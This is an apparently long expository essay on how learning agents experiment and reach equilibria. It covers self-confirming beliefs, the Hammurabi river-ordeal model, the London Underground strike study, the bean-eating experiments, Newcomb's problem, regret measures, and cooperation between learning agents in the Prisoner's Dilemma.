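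No Nash equilibrium leads to this outcome. Let p be the probability that the judge would favour Ann. In a Nash equilibrium, both players know p. Ann is willing not to sue only if 3p is at most 1, so p can be at most 1/3. Bob is willing not to sue only if 3(1 − p) is at most 1, so p must be at least 2/3. Both can't be true, so every Nash equilibrium involves some chance of a lawsuit. (The game is a version of an example that Fudenberg devised with the economist David Kreps.)

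In simpler games, false beliefs may lead only to outcomes that are also possible in a Nash equilibrium. Suppose a shop keeps its prices high because it wrongly fears that its only rival would respond to a cut with a ruinous price war. The same prices are possible in a Nash equilibrium where the rival really does plan a price war. The rival loses nothing by planning one, since the shop never cuts its prices. *Superstition and Rational Learning* proves a general result for games with at most two moves in a row, where nobody moves twice, chance plays no part, and no player can get the same payoff from two different actions. In these games, every self-confirming equilibrium leads to the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium, or to a random mixture of such outcomes.

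### What patience corrects

Economists distinguish between passive and active learning. As *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* explains, we learn passively by observing the consequences of what we do anyway, and actively by trying different things. A self-confirming equilibrium can survive any amount of passive learning. To find out which false beliefs can survive active learning, we need to know how much rational people would experiment.

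In *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium*, Fudenberg and Levine (1993) studied this question with a model of a large population in which people live for T periods. In each period, the oldest people leave, newcomers replace them, and everyone plays the game once with strangers drawn at random. People see only how their own games end. They start with beliefs that don't rule out any way the others might behave, revise them by Bayes's rule, and experiment whenever they expect it to increase their total discounted reward. In a *steady state*, the share of people who use each strategy stays the same from period to period.

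Fudenberg and Levine proved two results about these steady states:

1. As lives become longer while the discount factor stays fixed, the steady states approach self-confirming equilibria.
2. If people then also become more patient, so that the discount factor approaches 1, the steady states approach Nash equilibria.

The first result holds because people with a fixed discount factor experiment for a smaller share of their lives as their lives get longer. They spend the rest repeating one strategy, and see its results so often that they can hardly be wrong about them. Like Rothschild's shops, they can still be wrong about the strategies they gave up.

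Patience helps because, as with the Gittins index, more patient agents test an option more times before they give up on it. As the discount factor approaches 1, agents need a longer run of early failures to give up on B, and such a run becomes less likely if B is really better. Some agents will still be unlucky and give up on B, but their share of the population shrinks to zero.

In a population of patient Anns and Bobs, young people would sue a few times to see how judges rule. Depending on the rulings, the Anns, the Bobs, or both would learn that they gain by suing, and the peace between them would end.

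### Trial by river

The second law in the code of the Babylonian king Hammurabi required an accused person to jump into the river. If he drowned, the accuser got his house. If he survived, the accuser had to die for making a false charge, and the accused got the accuser's house. The law makes sense only if the guilty are more likely to drown than the innocent.

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *Superstition and Rational Learning*, ask why a society that could believe this would need such a complicated procedure. If people could be convinced that lightning strikes criminals, the society would not need accusers or a river. They propose that patient people would find out the truth about lightning, but not about the river.

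The numbers in this lightning example are made up. A crime is worth 1 to the criminal, being struck is worth −10, and lightning strikes one person in a hundred each period, whatever they do. Young people believe that it always strikes criminals. If they obey the law, they lose 0.1 per period on average. They expect a crime to bring them 1 − 10 = −9, although the true average is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

If everyone obeys the law because they falsely believe that crime is punished, no one sees what happens to criminals, so the belief is never corrected. This is a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, and it breaks down if people are patient. Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the belief is false expects to lose about 7.9 by committing one crime as a test. If the test shows that the belief is false, the person gains 1 in every later period, which is worth 99 with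 a discount factor of 0.99. The chance of this is just under 10 per cent, so the expected future gain is about 9.8, which exceeds the expected loss. Many young people will therefore try a crime, and those who survive will keep committing crimes.

The game with the river has two players. A suspect decides whether to commit a crime. If he does, an accuser names either the suspect or an innocent person, and the person named goes into the river. Let half of all people who jump in drown, guilty or not. Punishment again costs 10, and a false accusation is worth 1 to the accuser, perhaps because it gets rid of an enemy. The accuser believes that the innocent never drown. (The game doesn't let him stay silent.)

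| The accuser names | Reward he expects | True average reward |
|---|---|---|
| The guilty person | −5 | −5 |
| An innocent person | −9 | −4 |

Since accusers tell the truth, a crime brings the suspect an average of 1 − 5 = −4. Young suspects try crime, learn that it leaves them worse off, and stop. Crime becomes rare, so accusers rarely have anything to decide.

An accuser who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the belief about the river is false expects to lose 3.5 by testing it with a false accusation. If the belief is false, half of such tests will reveal this, so he has a 5 per cent chance of learning something useful. With a discount factor of 0.99, that chance would be worth about 5 to an accuser who faced a new case every period, so he would test the belief. But if he sees a crime only once in a thousand periods, he would have to wait so long to use what he learned that the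 chance is worth almost nothing to him now. Accusers therefore never find out that the river drowns the innocent as often as the guilty.

More patience doesn't solve this problem, because Fudenberg and Levine first let lives grow long and only then let people become more patient. For any given discount factor, sufficiently long lives make experiments by suspects so rare that accusers can't expect another case soon enough to care about it.

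The river ordeal is also necessary. If the court simply punished whomever the accuser named, he would know that a false accusation brings him 1 and a true one brings him nothing. He wouldn't need any beliefs about drowning to see that he should lie. Suspects would learn that criminals go free, and they would gain by committing crimes. The ordeal gives the accuser a reason to tell the truth, although that reason rests on a false belief.

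Patient people learn what happens if they depart from their usual behaviour, but may not learn what would happen if someone else then departed from theirs. *Superstition and Rational Learning* gives an example in which three players move in order, and each can end the game or pass. Whoever ends it gets 1 and the others get nothing. If all three pass, each gets 2. The third player would pass, but the second wrongly believes that she would end the game, and so would end it himself. The first player knows this and ends the game at once, getting 1 and leaving the others with nothing, when all three could have had 2. The second player could discover his mistake by passing once, but he hardly ever gets a turn.

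Fudenberg and Levine prove that such beliefs can survive among patient learners for some starting beliefs. They don't claim that they must, and in the Hammurabi game an outcome with crimes and false accusations is just as stable. An accuser who is himself the criminal could also run as many tests as he liked. The games are deliberately simplified, so they offer a possible reason why the river ordeal lasted, but not historical evidence for it.

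The coverage condition applies even to rare turns. If crimes never stopped entirely, and a hypothesis that recommended false accusations kept outpromising the accuser, he would have to keep testing it.

### Aversion to unknown odds

The agents in these models treat an unknown chance of success much like a known one. Suppose B succeeds either 90 or 30 per cent of the time, and the agent considers both equally likely. For the next round, the agent values B at 0.6, the same as an option known to succeed 60 per cent of the time. Many people would prefer the known odds, a preference economists call *ambiguity aversion*.

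In 2015 the economists Pierpaolo Battigalli, Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci proved that the set of self-confirming equilibria expands as players become more averse to ambiguity, provided that they can see their own rewards. In their model, an agent works out B's expected reward for each possible success rate, applies a function φ to each result, averages these values, and then reverses φ. The more φ curves, the more weight the bad possibilities get. In our example, B is worth the following:

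| Attitude to unknown odds | Value of B | Choice if A is known to pay 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No aversion: φ(x) = x | 0.60 | B |
| Some aversion: φ(x) = log x | 0.52 | B |
| More aversion: φ(x) = −1/x | 0.45 | A |
| Only the worst case counts | 0.30 | A |

Ambiguity aversion lowers the value of B but not of A, because the agent has taken A often enough to know its payoffs. Aversion therefore never makes an agent leave A, and it makes some agents stay who would otherwise have moved to B.

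An agent like this doesn't need to believe anything false. It may correctly believe there is a 50% chance that B is far better than A, and still choose A in every round. An agent that considered later rounds would have another reason to try B, which could outweigh its aversion.

### Taking 5 instead of 10

A self-confirming belief can also arise when an agent reasons about itself. In the *5-and-10 problem*, an agent can take either a 5-dollar note or a 10-dollar note, and wants as much money as possible. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant explain in their essay "Embedded Agency" how a computer program that knows its own code could end up with the 5 dollars. Suppose it chooses by looking for a proof about what it would get from each note:

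1. It finds a proof of the sentence "If I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0."
2. It therefore takes the 5.
3. In formal logic, "if P, then Q" counts as true whenever P is false. Since the agent doesn't take the 10, "if I take the 10, I get 0" is true.

The three steps show that if the sentence is provable, it is true. *Löb's theorem* says that if a formal system can prove this about a sentence, it can also prove the sentence itself. So the proof exists, and the agent may find it before any better one. The agent's belief is then true in the logician's sense, but the agent can't use it to predict what would happen if it took the 10.

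An agent that learns from experience can get stuck in the same way without any logic, if it starts out expecting nothing from the 10-dollar note. Random exploration solves this problem as long as the chance of exploring does not fall too fast. Suppose that, starting in round 2, the agent takes the 10 with probability 1/n in round n, whatever it believes. The chance that it hasn't yet done so by round N is

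1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (N − 1)/N = 1/N,

which is one in a million by round one million. If the probability were 1/n² instead, the agent would have an even chance of never taking the 10 at all. The auction's allowances have to meet a similar demand, since each hypothesis must receive an unlimited total. Coverage can do the same work without chance, because "take the 10, and expect 10" promises more than the agent expects from the 5.

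When many people learn from one another, someone may have to make them explore. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) considers customers who choose among products using reviews by earlier customers. Each customer cares about their own results, but testing a product also benefits everyone who later reads the review. The paper concludes that exploration prompted from outside is necessary even if the customers do some exploring on their own.

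### A strike on the London Underground

In February 2014 a two-day strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of that time, forcing many commuters to explore other routes. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used electronic ticket records to see whether people went back to their old routes afterwards. They followed 18,113 commuters who travelled every working morning from 20 January to 14 February, including at least one of the strike days.

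The strike did not affect everyone, so Larcom and colleagues could compare commuters who had to change their plans with those who didn't. But the records show only where people entered and left the network, which makes it hard to tell who was affected. Larcom and colleagues therefore tried several definitions:

| Who counts as affected | Fall in use of the usual journey | Extra share of regular commuters who switched | Change in travel time |
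|---|---|---|---|
| People who left their usual journey during the strike | 5.7 points | 5.4 points | −1.2% |
| People whose usual station closed | 0.9 points | 2.6 points | −0.5% |
| People whose travel time changed by at least 20% | 2.1 points | 1.2 points | −0.5% |

All the figures compare affected commuters with unaffected ones. The middle column covers only people who had made exactly the same journey every morning before the strike, and counts those who made a different journey on the last working day in the data.

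Larcom and colleagues prefer the first definition because the other two probably count some affected commuters as unaffected. But the first has a drawback too, because people who readily changed their route during the strike may have been more likely to change it later anyway. The second definition is less prone to this problem, since commuters didn't choose which stations closed. It gives smaller effects in the same direction.

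The old routes were available again after the strike, so people who kept to a new one presumably liked it better. They could have tried it earlier. One reason they hadn't may be the Underground map, which shows how the lines connect but distorts distances. Covent Garden and Leicester Square, for example, are only 260 metres apart, yet many people take the train between them. The strike tended to change behaviour more in areas where the map is more distorted, as we would expect if false beliefs about distances had kept people from trying better routes. However, some commuters may never have thought about other routes.

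Not looking for a better route could still have been rational if the trouble of looking outweighed the expected benefit. Larcom and colleagues estimate that affected commuters saved about 40 seconds a day on average, counting those who found nothing better. Using an earlier study of how commuting affects people's satisfaction with life, they value this saving at about £380 over four years. Avoiding the test would therefore be rational only for a commuter who found one day on an unfamiliar route more unpleasant than losing £380, which they consider implausible. On this estimate, the commuters tested less than even the Bayesian standard requires.

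The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the savings last for four years, since the data cover only six working days after the strike. The daily saving is also only about half as large under the definition based on closed stations, which would lower the estimate to roughly £160 to £190, still a lot for one day's inconvenience.

The strike added about 4.5 minutes to each journey for affected commuters, or 18 minutes over two days. At 40 seconds a day, they would make up this time in 27 working days.

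The published version of *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, by Larcom, Rauch and Willems, makes the slightly weaker claim that search costs "alone" are unlikely to explain the behaviour. According to Ormerod's *Mind the gap*, the published study used data on nearly 100,000 commuters, so its detailed figures may differ from those given here.

### Learning which beans to eat

The strike shows that people can miss good options, but it doesn't show directly what they believed about them. In *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (2004), the psychologists Fazio, Eiser and Shook reported laboratory experiments that measured beliefs. Students played a computer game in which they decided which beans to eat. The beans differed in shape and number of speckles. In the first experiment, eating a good bean added 10 units of energy and eating a bad one took away 10. A student who refused a bean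 didn't find out what it would have done.

After seeing each of 36 beans three times, the students had to say which were good and which were bad. In the first experiment, 88 students correctly identified 77 per cent of the bad beans but only 61 per cent of the good ones.

According to Fazio and colleagues, the gap arises because students discover only one kind of mistake. A student who thinks a bad bean is good will eat it and find out, but one who thinks a good bean is bad will refuse it and go on being wrong.

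Another possible explanation is that people pay more attention to bad results. The second experiment, with 208 students, could distinguish between the two explanations because half the students played as before, while the others also saw what each bean they refused would have done. The gap remained among the students who saw only the results of their own choices, but disappeared among those who saw all results. Greater attention to bad results should have produced the gap in both groups.

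Two more experiments tried to change how many beans students ate. In one, students first completed mazes in which an animal either looked for food or fled from a predator, and the instructions for the bean game stressed either gains or losses. Students in the food-and-gains group ate 69 per cent of the beans they saw, compared with 56 per cent in the other group, and had a smaller gap between how well they learned bad beans and good ones. In the other experiment, good beans were worth 10 and bad ones −2 for some students, and 2 and −10 for the rest. The first group ate 73 per cent and the second 63 per cent, and again the group that ate more had the smaller gap. Later studies with the game have repeatedly found that students learn bad beans better than good ones.

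Fazio and colleagues also showed the students new beans that were as similar to known good beans as to known bad ones. The students tended to call these bad, even if they had seen the result of every bean during the game. So people may start with a low opinion of an untried option for reasons other than missing feedback, and the missing feedback then keeps them from correcting it.

The students' mistakes about good beans don't prove that they tested too little. In the version where good beans were worth 2 and bad ones −10, if an unfamiliar bean is equally likely to be either, eating it once loses 4 on average. If it turns out to be good, the student can eat it twice more and gain 4, but this happens only half the time, so the later gain averages 2. If one bean reveals nothing about the others, the student does better to refuse the unfamiliar bean every time, and may then keep a false belief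 about it. But similar beans usually had similar effects in this game. A student who noticed this could learn about several beans by eating one, and the test might then be worth the expected loss.

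## Testing when others predict the agent's choices

Customers, rivals and negotiating partners can adjust to what they expect an agent to do, so the reward from an option may depend on how likely the agent was to take it. This makes it harder to say what a test of that option measures. A bean, by contrast, has the same effect whether or not anyone expected the student to eat it.

Oesterheld and colleagues use an extreme example they call the *Simplified Adversarial Offer*. Option A pays 0.5. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program picks A when run on this same choice, and nothing otherwise. For example, someone with a copy of the program could run it before each round and set B's payoff to 1 only if the program picks A.

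A Bayesian agent that can work out everything that follows from its knowledge runs into a contradiction here. If it knows it will take A, it knows that box B is full, so it takes B. If it knows it will take B, it knows that box B is empty, so it takes A. No agent that chooses without randomness can satisfy the usual Bayesian standard in this problem.

A BRIA can handle the problem. The hypothesis "take A, and expect 0.5" is always right, so the agent's reward must average at least 0.5 in the long run. Since B yields no reward whenever the agent takes it, the agent must take A in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

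The hypothesis "take B, and expect 1" loses 1 on every test. The auction agent gets the same results as it would if B were always worthless, so it again takes B seven times in a million rounds. In nearly all the other rounds, box B contains a reward of 1. But the agent could not have got it, because a program that took B would have found the box empty.

### Regret and private coin tosses

Regret counts the full boxes that the agent left behind. Suppose an agent without any randomness takes A in some share of the rounds. If we hold the contents of the boxes fixed, its regret is as follows:

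| Share of rounds in which the agent takes A | Its average reward | Always taking A | Always taking B | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3/4 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The regret is never below 0.25 per round, so no deterministic agent can meet the requirement that average regret go to zero. The agent with the least regret takes A half the time and earns half as much as an agent that always takes A.

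Regret minimisation becomes possible if the agent can randomise in a way that nobody else can predict. Oesterheld and colleagues point to the Exp4 algorithm, which gives each adviser a weight, chooses an option at random according to the weights, and then raises the weights of advisers whose options did well. Exp4 divides each reward by the probability of choosing the option that earned it, as Chen and colleagues do with their experts' scores.

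Suppose the person who fills box B knows the probability that the agent takes A, but not how the coin will land. The box is then full with that probability, whatever the agent does in the round. If the agent takes A half the time, both options average 0.5 and it has no regret. If it takes A three quarters of the time, the box is full more often, and the agent's average reward rises to 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.56. But its regret also rises, to about 0.19. So private coin tosses make zero regret possible, but the policy with no regret does not earn the most.

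Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can nearly always randomise in practice. To predict such an agent's choice, an adversary would need its code, the exact state of the machine, and all its input from cameras and other random sources. They still think a theory of rational choice should assume as little as possible about the agent's situation, and private randomness may sometimes be unavailable. Their more serious objection is that minimising regret can require an agent to minimise its own reward, even if it can randomise freely.

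### Newcomb's problem

The example comes from a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes it with a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Someone who can predict the agent's policy has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expects the agent to one-box, and nothing if he expects it to two-box.

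Oesterheld and colleagues adapt this to rewards between 0 and 1. Let p be the probability that the agent takes one box. One-boxing pays 1/4 + p/2, and two-boxing pays p/4 more than that. The agent's expected reward is therefore

1/4 + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4.

Two-boxing never yields a smaller reward than one-boxing, so the regret is the reward from two-boxing, 1/4 + 3p/4, minus this expected reward. The difference is p²/4.

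| Probability of one-boxing | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | Agent's expected reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Reward and regret both rise with p. To have no regret, an agent must always take both boxes, which gives it a reward of 1/4, while an agent that always takes one box gets 3/4. Measuring regret as a ratio doesn't help, because the two-boxer gets all of what the better option would have given it, and the one-boxer gets only three quarters.

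A BRIA that doesn't randomise gets 1/4 whenever it takes both boxes and 3/4 whenever it takes one, because p is then 1. The agent therefore always gets the predicted reward when it follows the hypothesis "take one box, and expect 3/4", so it learns to take one box almost always. In problems like this, BRIAs generally choose as *evidential decision theory* recommends. Under that theory, an option is valued by the reward the agent should expect on learning that it has chosen that option.

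If two-boxing paid the same as one-boxing, 1/4 + p/2, every policy would have zero regret, so aiming for low regret would not help an agent decide what to do. Yet an agent that always took one box would earn three times as much as an agent that always took both.

Defenders of two-boxing can reply that the boxes are already full or empty when the agent chooses, so taking both adds p/4, whatever p is. The one-boxer gives up a quarter of a point in every round, and earns more only because the predictor makes better offers to agents who take one box. The two-boxer gets 1/4, but no option available to it was worth more. On this view, regret is a good measure of rationality because it compares only the rewards the agent could choose between, while total reward also depends on how others treat the agent.

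They can also agree that it would be wise to become a one-boxer before the predictor fills the boxes. That would be a different choice, made when it could still affect what the boxes contain.

This reply is harder to apply to a learner that never randomises. It may face the choice thousands of times, getting 3/4 whenever it takes one box and 1/4 whenever it takes both, and it never sees evidence that two-boxing gives a higher reward. To conclude that it does, the learner must rely on a claim about what it would have received from a choice it didn't make. Oesterheld and colleagues leave such rewards undefined, so they can't state the two-boxer's argument within their theory. A learner that randomises has different evidence, because it can take both boxes when the predictor expected it to take one.

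### Opponents who react to earlier rounds

Many opponents can't predict what an agent will do, but remember what it did. The standard example is the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The agent's rewards might be as follows, and the other player's rewards mirror them:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.6 | 0 |
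| Agent defects | 1 | 0.2 |

Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the other player uses *tit-for-tat*, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the agent's previous choice. An agent that always cooperates then gets 0.6 per round, while one that always defects gets 1 in the first round and 0.2 in each later round.

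Regret is again lower for the worse policy, because it is calculated with the other player's choices held fixed. An agent that always cooperates has a regret of 0.4 per round, since defecting would have yielded 1, and an agent that always defects has none.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that this comparison loses much of its meaning when opponents react. It assumes that the agent secretly makes different choices while the opponent still responds to the original ones. A learner could even exploit the definition by "learning how to make its competitors look bad". Suppose that after a certain choice, every option gives no reward in the next round. By repeating that choice, the learner gets almost no reward but also has almost no regret, since the alternatives would have given no reward either.

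They propose *policy regret*, which compares the agent's reward with what it would have earned if it had made other choices from the start and the opponent had reacted to those. If u_t(x₁, …, x_t) is the reward in round t after the choices x₁ to x_t, then policy regret is

max over a of Σ u_t(a, …, a) − E[Σ u_t(x₁, …, x_t)].

In ordinary regret, the first sum contains u_t(x₁, …, x_{t−1}, a), so only the choice in round t changes. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that always defects has a policy regret of about 0.4 per round and one that always cooperates has none, which reverses their ranking under ordinary regret.

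An agent needs longer tests to do well by this standard. A single round of defection after a period of cooperation earns a reward of 1, and it lowers the agent's reward only in the next round. The table shows the average reward per round for stretches of the same action of different lengths, when the agent took the opposite action just before each stretch.

| Length of the stretch | Defecting | Cooperating |
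|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 rounds | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 5 rounds | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 10 rounds | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| 100 rounds | 0.21 | 0.59 |

In 2006 Daniela Pucci de Farias and Nimrod Megiddo published a method that gradually lengthens the tests. The agent follows one expert for a stretch of rounds and records the average reward. It usually returns to the expert with the best average but occasionally picks one at random. Each time it returns to an expert, it follows that expert for longer. Against tit-for-tat, an expert who recommends defection may have the higher average reward in the early stretches, but cooperation brings a higher average reward in the later, longer ones.

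De Farias and Megiddo did not express their results in terms of regret, so the results are hard to compare directly with later work. Arora and colleagues note that De Farias and Megiddo's analysis assumes that, at any point in the game, the agent can learn the true value of repeating an action by repeating it for long enough. Under this assumption, a single early mistake can't spoil all later rewards.

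Arora and colleagues use stretches of equal length. They take any ordinary bandit algorithm, let it choose an option, repeat that option for τ rounds, and then give the algorithm only the average reward. If the algorithm's regret over J rounds is at most R(J), and the opponent remembers only the last m rounds, then the policy regret over T rounds is at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term is the algorithm's own regret over T/τ choices, each of which now lasts τ rounds. The second covers the start of each stretch, when the opponent is still reacting to the previous one, and the third covers an incomplete stretch at the end. Tit-for-tat depends only on the previous round, so m is 1. For a million rounds and an algorithm whose regret is about √J after J choices, stretches of 100 rounds give a bound of 10,000 + 10,000 + 100, or about 0.02 per round.

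No method works against every opponent with unlimited memory. Suppose there are two options, and the opponent knows which one the learner is more likely to take in the first round. If the learner takes that option, every later reward is 0, and otherwise every later reward is 1. On average, the learner loses at least half of the available reward, whatever it learns afterwards.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that an agent sometimes cannot have both low regret and low policy regret. Against an opponent playing tit-for-tat, for example, every round of cooperation adds at least 0.2 to the agent's ordinary regret. To keep that regret low, the agent must defect almost always, which earns it only about 0.2 per round. To keep policy regret low, it must earn about 0.6 per round, which it can do only by cooperating almost always.

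The conflict disappears if both players use learning algorithms that have low regret and are *stable*, meaning that the last few rounds hardly change their choice probabilities. Many common algorithms are stable, but tit-for-tat is not, because a single defection changes its next choice completely.

A BRIA doesn't learn to cooperate with tit-for-tat either. One hypothesis can recommend defection in every round, promising 1 after the agent has cooperated and 0.2 after it has defected. These promises are always true (apart from the first round, which can't matter in the limit), so the agent must match them, and it can earn that much only by defecting almost always. This happens because the agent is myopic and judges a test by the reward in a single round.

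Policy regret accounts for reactions to the agent's earlier choices, but it still mishandles predictions of the current one, so it doesn't solve the problem of the Adversarial Offer. If a program always takes A whatever has happened before, box B is full in every round, and a series of Bs would seem to pay 1 per round. The program therefore has a regret of 0.5 by this standard too.

### How two BRIAs can learn to cooperate

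When two learners that minimise ordinary regret play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other repeatedly, they must end up defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two BRIAs can instead cooperate almost all the time, even though each cares only about the present round. In the usual theory of repeated games, by contrast, players cooperate because they fear retaliation in later rounds.

The proof describes two agents that share a source of random numbers which the hypotheses can't foresee. The random numbers determine which of five things happens in each round. We can choose the probabilities like this:

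| Probability | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Reward of agent 1 | Reward of agent 2 | Purpose of the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 0.6 | 0.6 | No test |
| 0.01 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 1 | Agent 1 tests cooperation |
| 0.01 | Defects | Defects | 0.2 | 0.2 | Agent 1 tests defection |
| 0.01 | Defects | Cooperates | 1 | 0 | Agent 2 tests cooperation |
| 0.01 | Defects | Defects | 0.2 | 0.2 | Agent 2 tests defection |

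Whenever one agent runs a test, the other makes the choice that is worst for it. Both agents always give an estimate of 0.5. We need to check only agent 1, since the same argument applies to agent 2.

1. **No overestimation.** Agent 1 earns 0.96 × 0.6 + 0.01 × (0 + 0.2 + 1 + 0.2) = 0.59 per round on average, which is more than its estimate.
2. **Coverage.** Any hypothesis that agent 1 rejects promises more than 0.5. If it recommends defection, it receives 0.2 in each test, so its record falls by more than 0.3. If it recommends cooperation, it receives nothing and its record falls by more than 0.5. A hypothesis can't tell in advance when the tests will come, so if it outpromises the agent infinitely often, it will also do so in infinitely many test rounds. Its record therefore falls without limit.

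Both agents are BRIAs, and they cooperate with each other in 96 per cent of rounds. We can bring this rate as close to 100 per cent as we like by making tests rarer.

Game theorists call results of this kind *folk theorems*. This one also allows much less cooperative outcomes. A player can secure 0.2 by defecting, and the construction works for any pattern of play that gives both players more than that. For example, agent 1 could defect against a cooperating partner in 62.5 per cent of rounds, while both cooperate in the rest. Agent 1 would then average 0.85 and agent 2 only 0.225, not counting tests. The criterion guarantees each agent a long-run average of at least 0.2, because following the hypothesis "defect, and expect 0.2" never yields less than 0.2.

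The construction's weak point is the timing of the tests. Agent 2 cooperates in 97 per cent of rounds, and agent 1 would get 1 by defecting in any of them. But agent 1 counts a defection as a test only when agent 2 is defecting too. In a million rounds, it tests defection about 10,000 times and gets 0.2 each time. It also defects about 10,000 times while agent 2 is testing cooperation and gets 1 each time, but it leaves these rounds out of the record.

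The same trick can make Agent 1 reject a good hypothesis. "Cooperate, and expect 0.55" would be an excellent one, since cooperation yields 0.6 in about 960,000 of the million rounds. But Agent 1 may reject it forever, because the only rounds Agent 1 counts are the 10,000 or so in which cooperation yields nothing. Self-confirming beliefs usually persist because nobody tests them, but here Agent 1 keeps testing the hypothesis and its records remain misleading.

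### What makes a test fair

For bets on the digits of π, Oesterheld and colleagues exclude unfairly timed tests by assuming that the agent can't predict the rewards. In a game, the corresponding assumption would be that the agent's tests are uncorrelated with the other player's choices.

Suppose we add this requirement and the other player cooperates in a share q of the rounds. Fair tests of defection then pay q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.8q on average, while fair tests of cooperation pay 0.6q. A hypothesis that recommends defection and promises slightly less than 0.2 + 0.8q will have a rising record, so the agent must come to estimate at least that much and earn it. Cooperating earns the agent 0.2 or 0.4 less than defecting against the same choice, so it can earn enough only by defecting in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

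The same argument applies to the other player, so both end up defecting and getting 0.2. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the game. In the construction above, fair tests of defection would yield 0.976 on average, and cooperation would soon end.

Like ordinary regret, this remedy treats the other player's choices as fixed, which would be a mistake for an agent playing against an exact copy of itself. On AXRP, Oesterheld explains that two identical BRIAs will learn to cooperate if nothing makes them differ. If a hypothesis that recommends defection wins the auction in one agent, its counterpart wins in the other, so both defect and get 0.2, and neither can get the reward of 1 for defecting alone.

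Suppose the auction has the same allowances as before, with "cooperate, and expect 0.6" first on the list and "defect, and expect 1" second. Both copies test defection together in rounds 7, 33 and 162, and after that each test comes at about five times the round number of the previous one. In a million rounds they test it eight times, and each copy loses 3.2 in total.

The copies' tests are completely correlated with the other player's choices, but nobody has timed them to fail. Their records look just like those in the folk theorem, because defection yields 0.2 in every test. The two cases differ in what would happen if one agent moved its tests to other rounds. In the folk theorem, the partner would usually be cooperating in those rounds, so defection would yield 1. A copy would move its tests too, so defection would still yield 0.2.

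Cooperation between copies is also fragile. Oesterheld suggests a hypothesis that recommends defection depending on the colour of a spot on the wall. Suppose each agent faces a different wall, and each spot is independently dark in one round out of ten. If both agents contain the hypothesis "defect when the spot is dark, and expect 0.9", then when one agent follows it and defects, the other cooperates nine times out of ten. The defecting agent's average reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, which is above the expected 0.9, so the hypothesis wins the auction in the rounds when the spot is dark.

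Other hypotheses can do the same with other colours. If the other agent already defects in a share d of rounds, a further defection of this kind yields 1 − 0.8d on average, while cooperation yields 0.6(1 − d). Defection is always better, so cooperation eventually disappears.

Oesterheld says that different versions of the paper make different assumptions, some of which lead to Nash equilibrium and others to the folk theorem. The published version proves the folk theorem, although its conclusion still says that the theory justifies Nash equilibrium play. He isn't sure whether agents can learn to cooperate without being tuned to be exact copies. In his informal experiments they have generally learned to defect. He adds that the hypotheses in those experiments were simple and weren't designed to coordinate with the other agent's hypotheses.

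He suggests that hypotheses could include requests to be tested at particular times, so that hypotheses in two different agents could coordinate cooperation in the same rounds. This might make cooperation easier to reach, but it would give up the idea that tests should be independent of what the other player does.

Some pricing algorithms also lead sellers to a Nash equilibrium. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) studies sellers whose algorithms receive only the seller's own profit at the price it set. Competition authorities worry that such algorithms might learn to keep prices high together, like two players who cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. For a class of algorithms that rely on each price's average profit so far, the paper proves that the sellers reach a Nash equilibrium in some standard models of price competition.

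*infra bayesian haggling*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, sketches a theory in which learning agents converge to a "haggling equilibrium" instead of a Nash equilibrium. The essay presents this as one way a theory of several agents might look, and describes even the broad shape of the answer as very uncertain.

### Tests that come as a surprise

Bell and colleagues study learners that keep an estimate of the reward from each action. These learners usually take the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes try one at random. In their version of Newcomb's problem, p is again the probability of one-boxing. One-boxing pays 10 with probability p and otherwise nothing. Two-boxing pays 15 with probability p and otherwise 5. The predictor knows p, but not what the learner will do in a particular round.

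Suppose a learner takes one box 99 per cent of the time. It averages 9.9 when it takes one box and 14.9 when it takes both, so it starts to take both more often. The predictor then fills the opaque box less often, and both averages fall, but two-boxing stays 5 ahead. If the learner settles on a choice, it settles on two-boxing and gets 5 per round, although always one-boxing would give it 10.

Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner's policy converges and its estimates become accurate for every action, the policy it converges to must be *ratifiable*. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward, given that the environment responds to that policy. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. If two players in a symmetric game use the same policy, that policy is ratifiable exactly when their both playing it is a Nash equilibrium.

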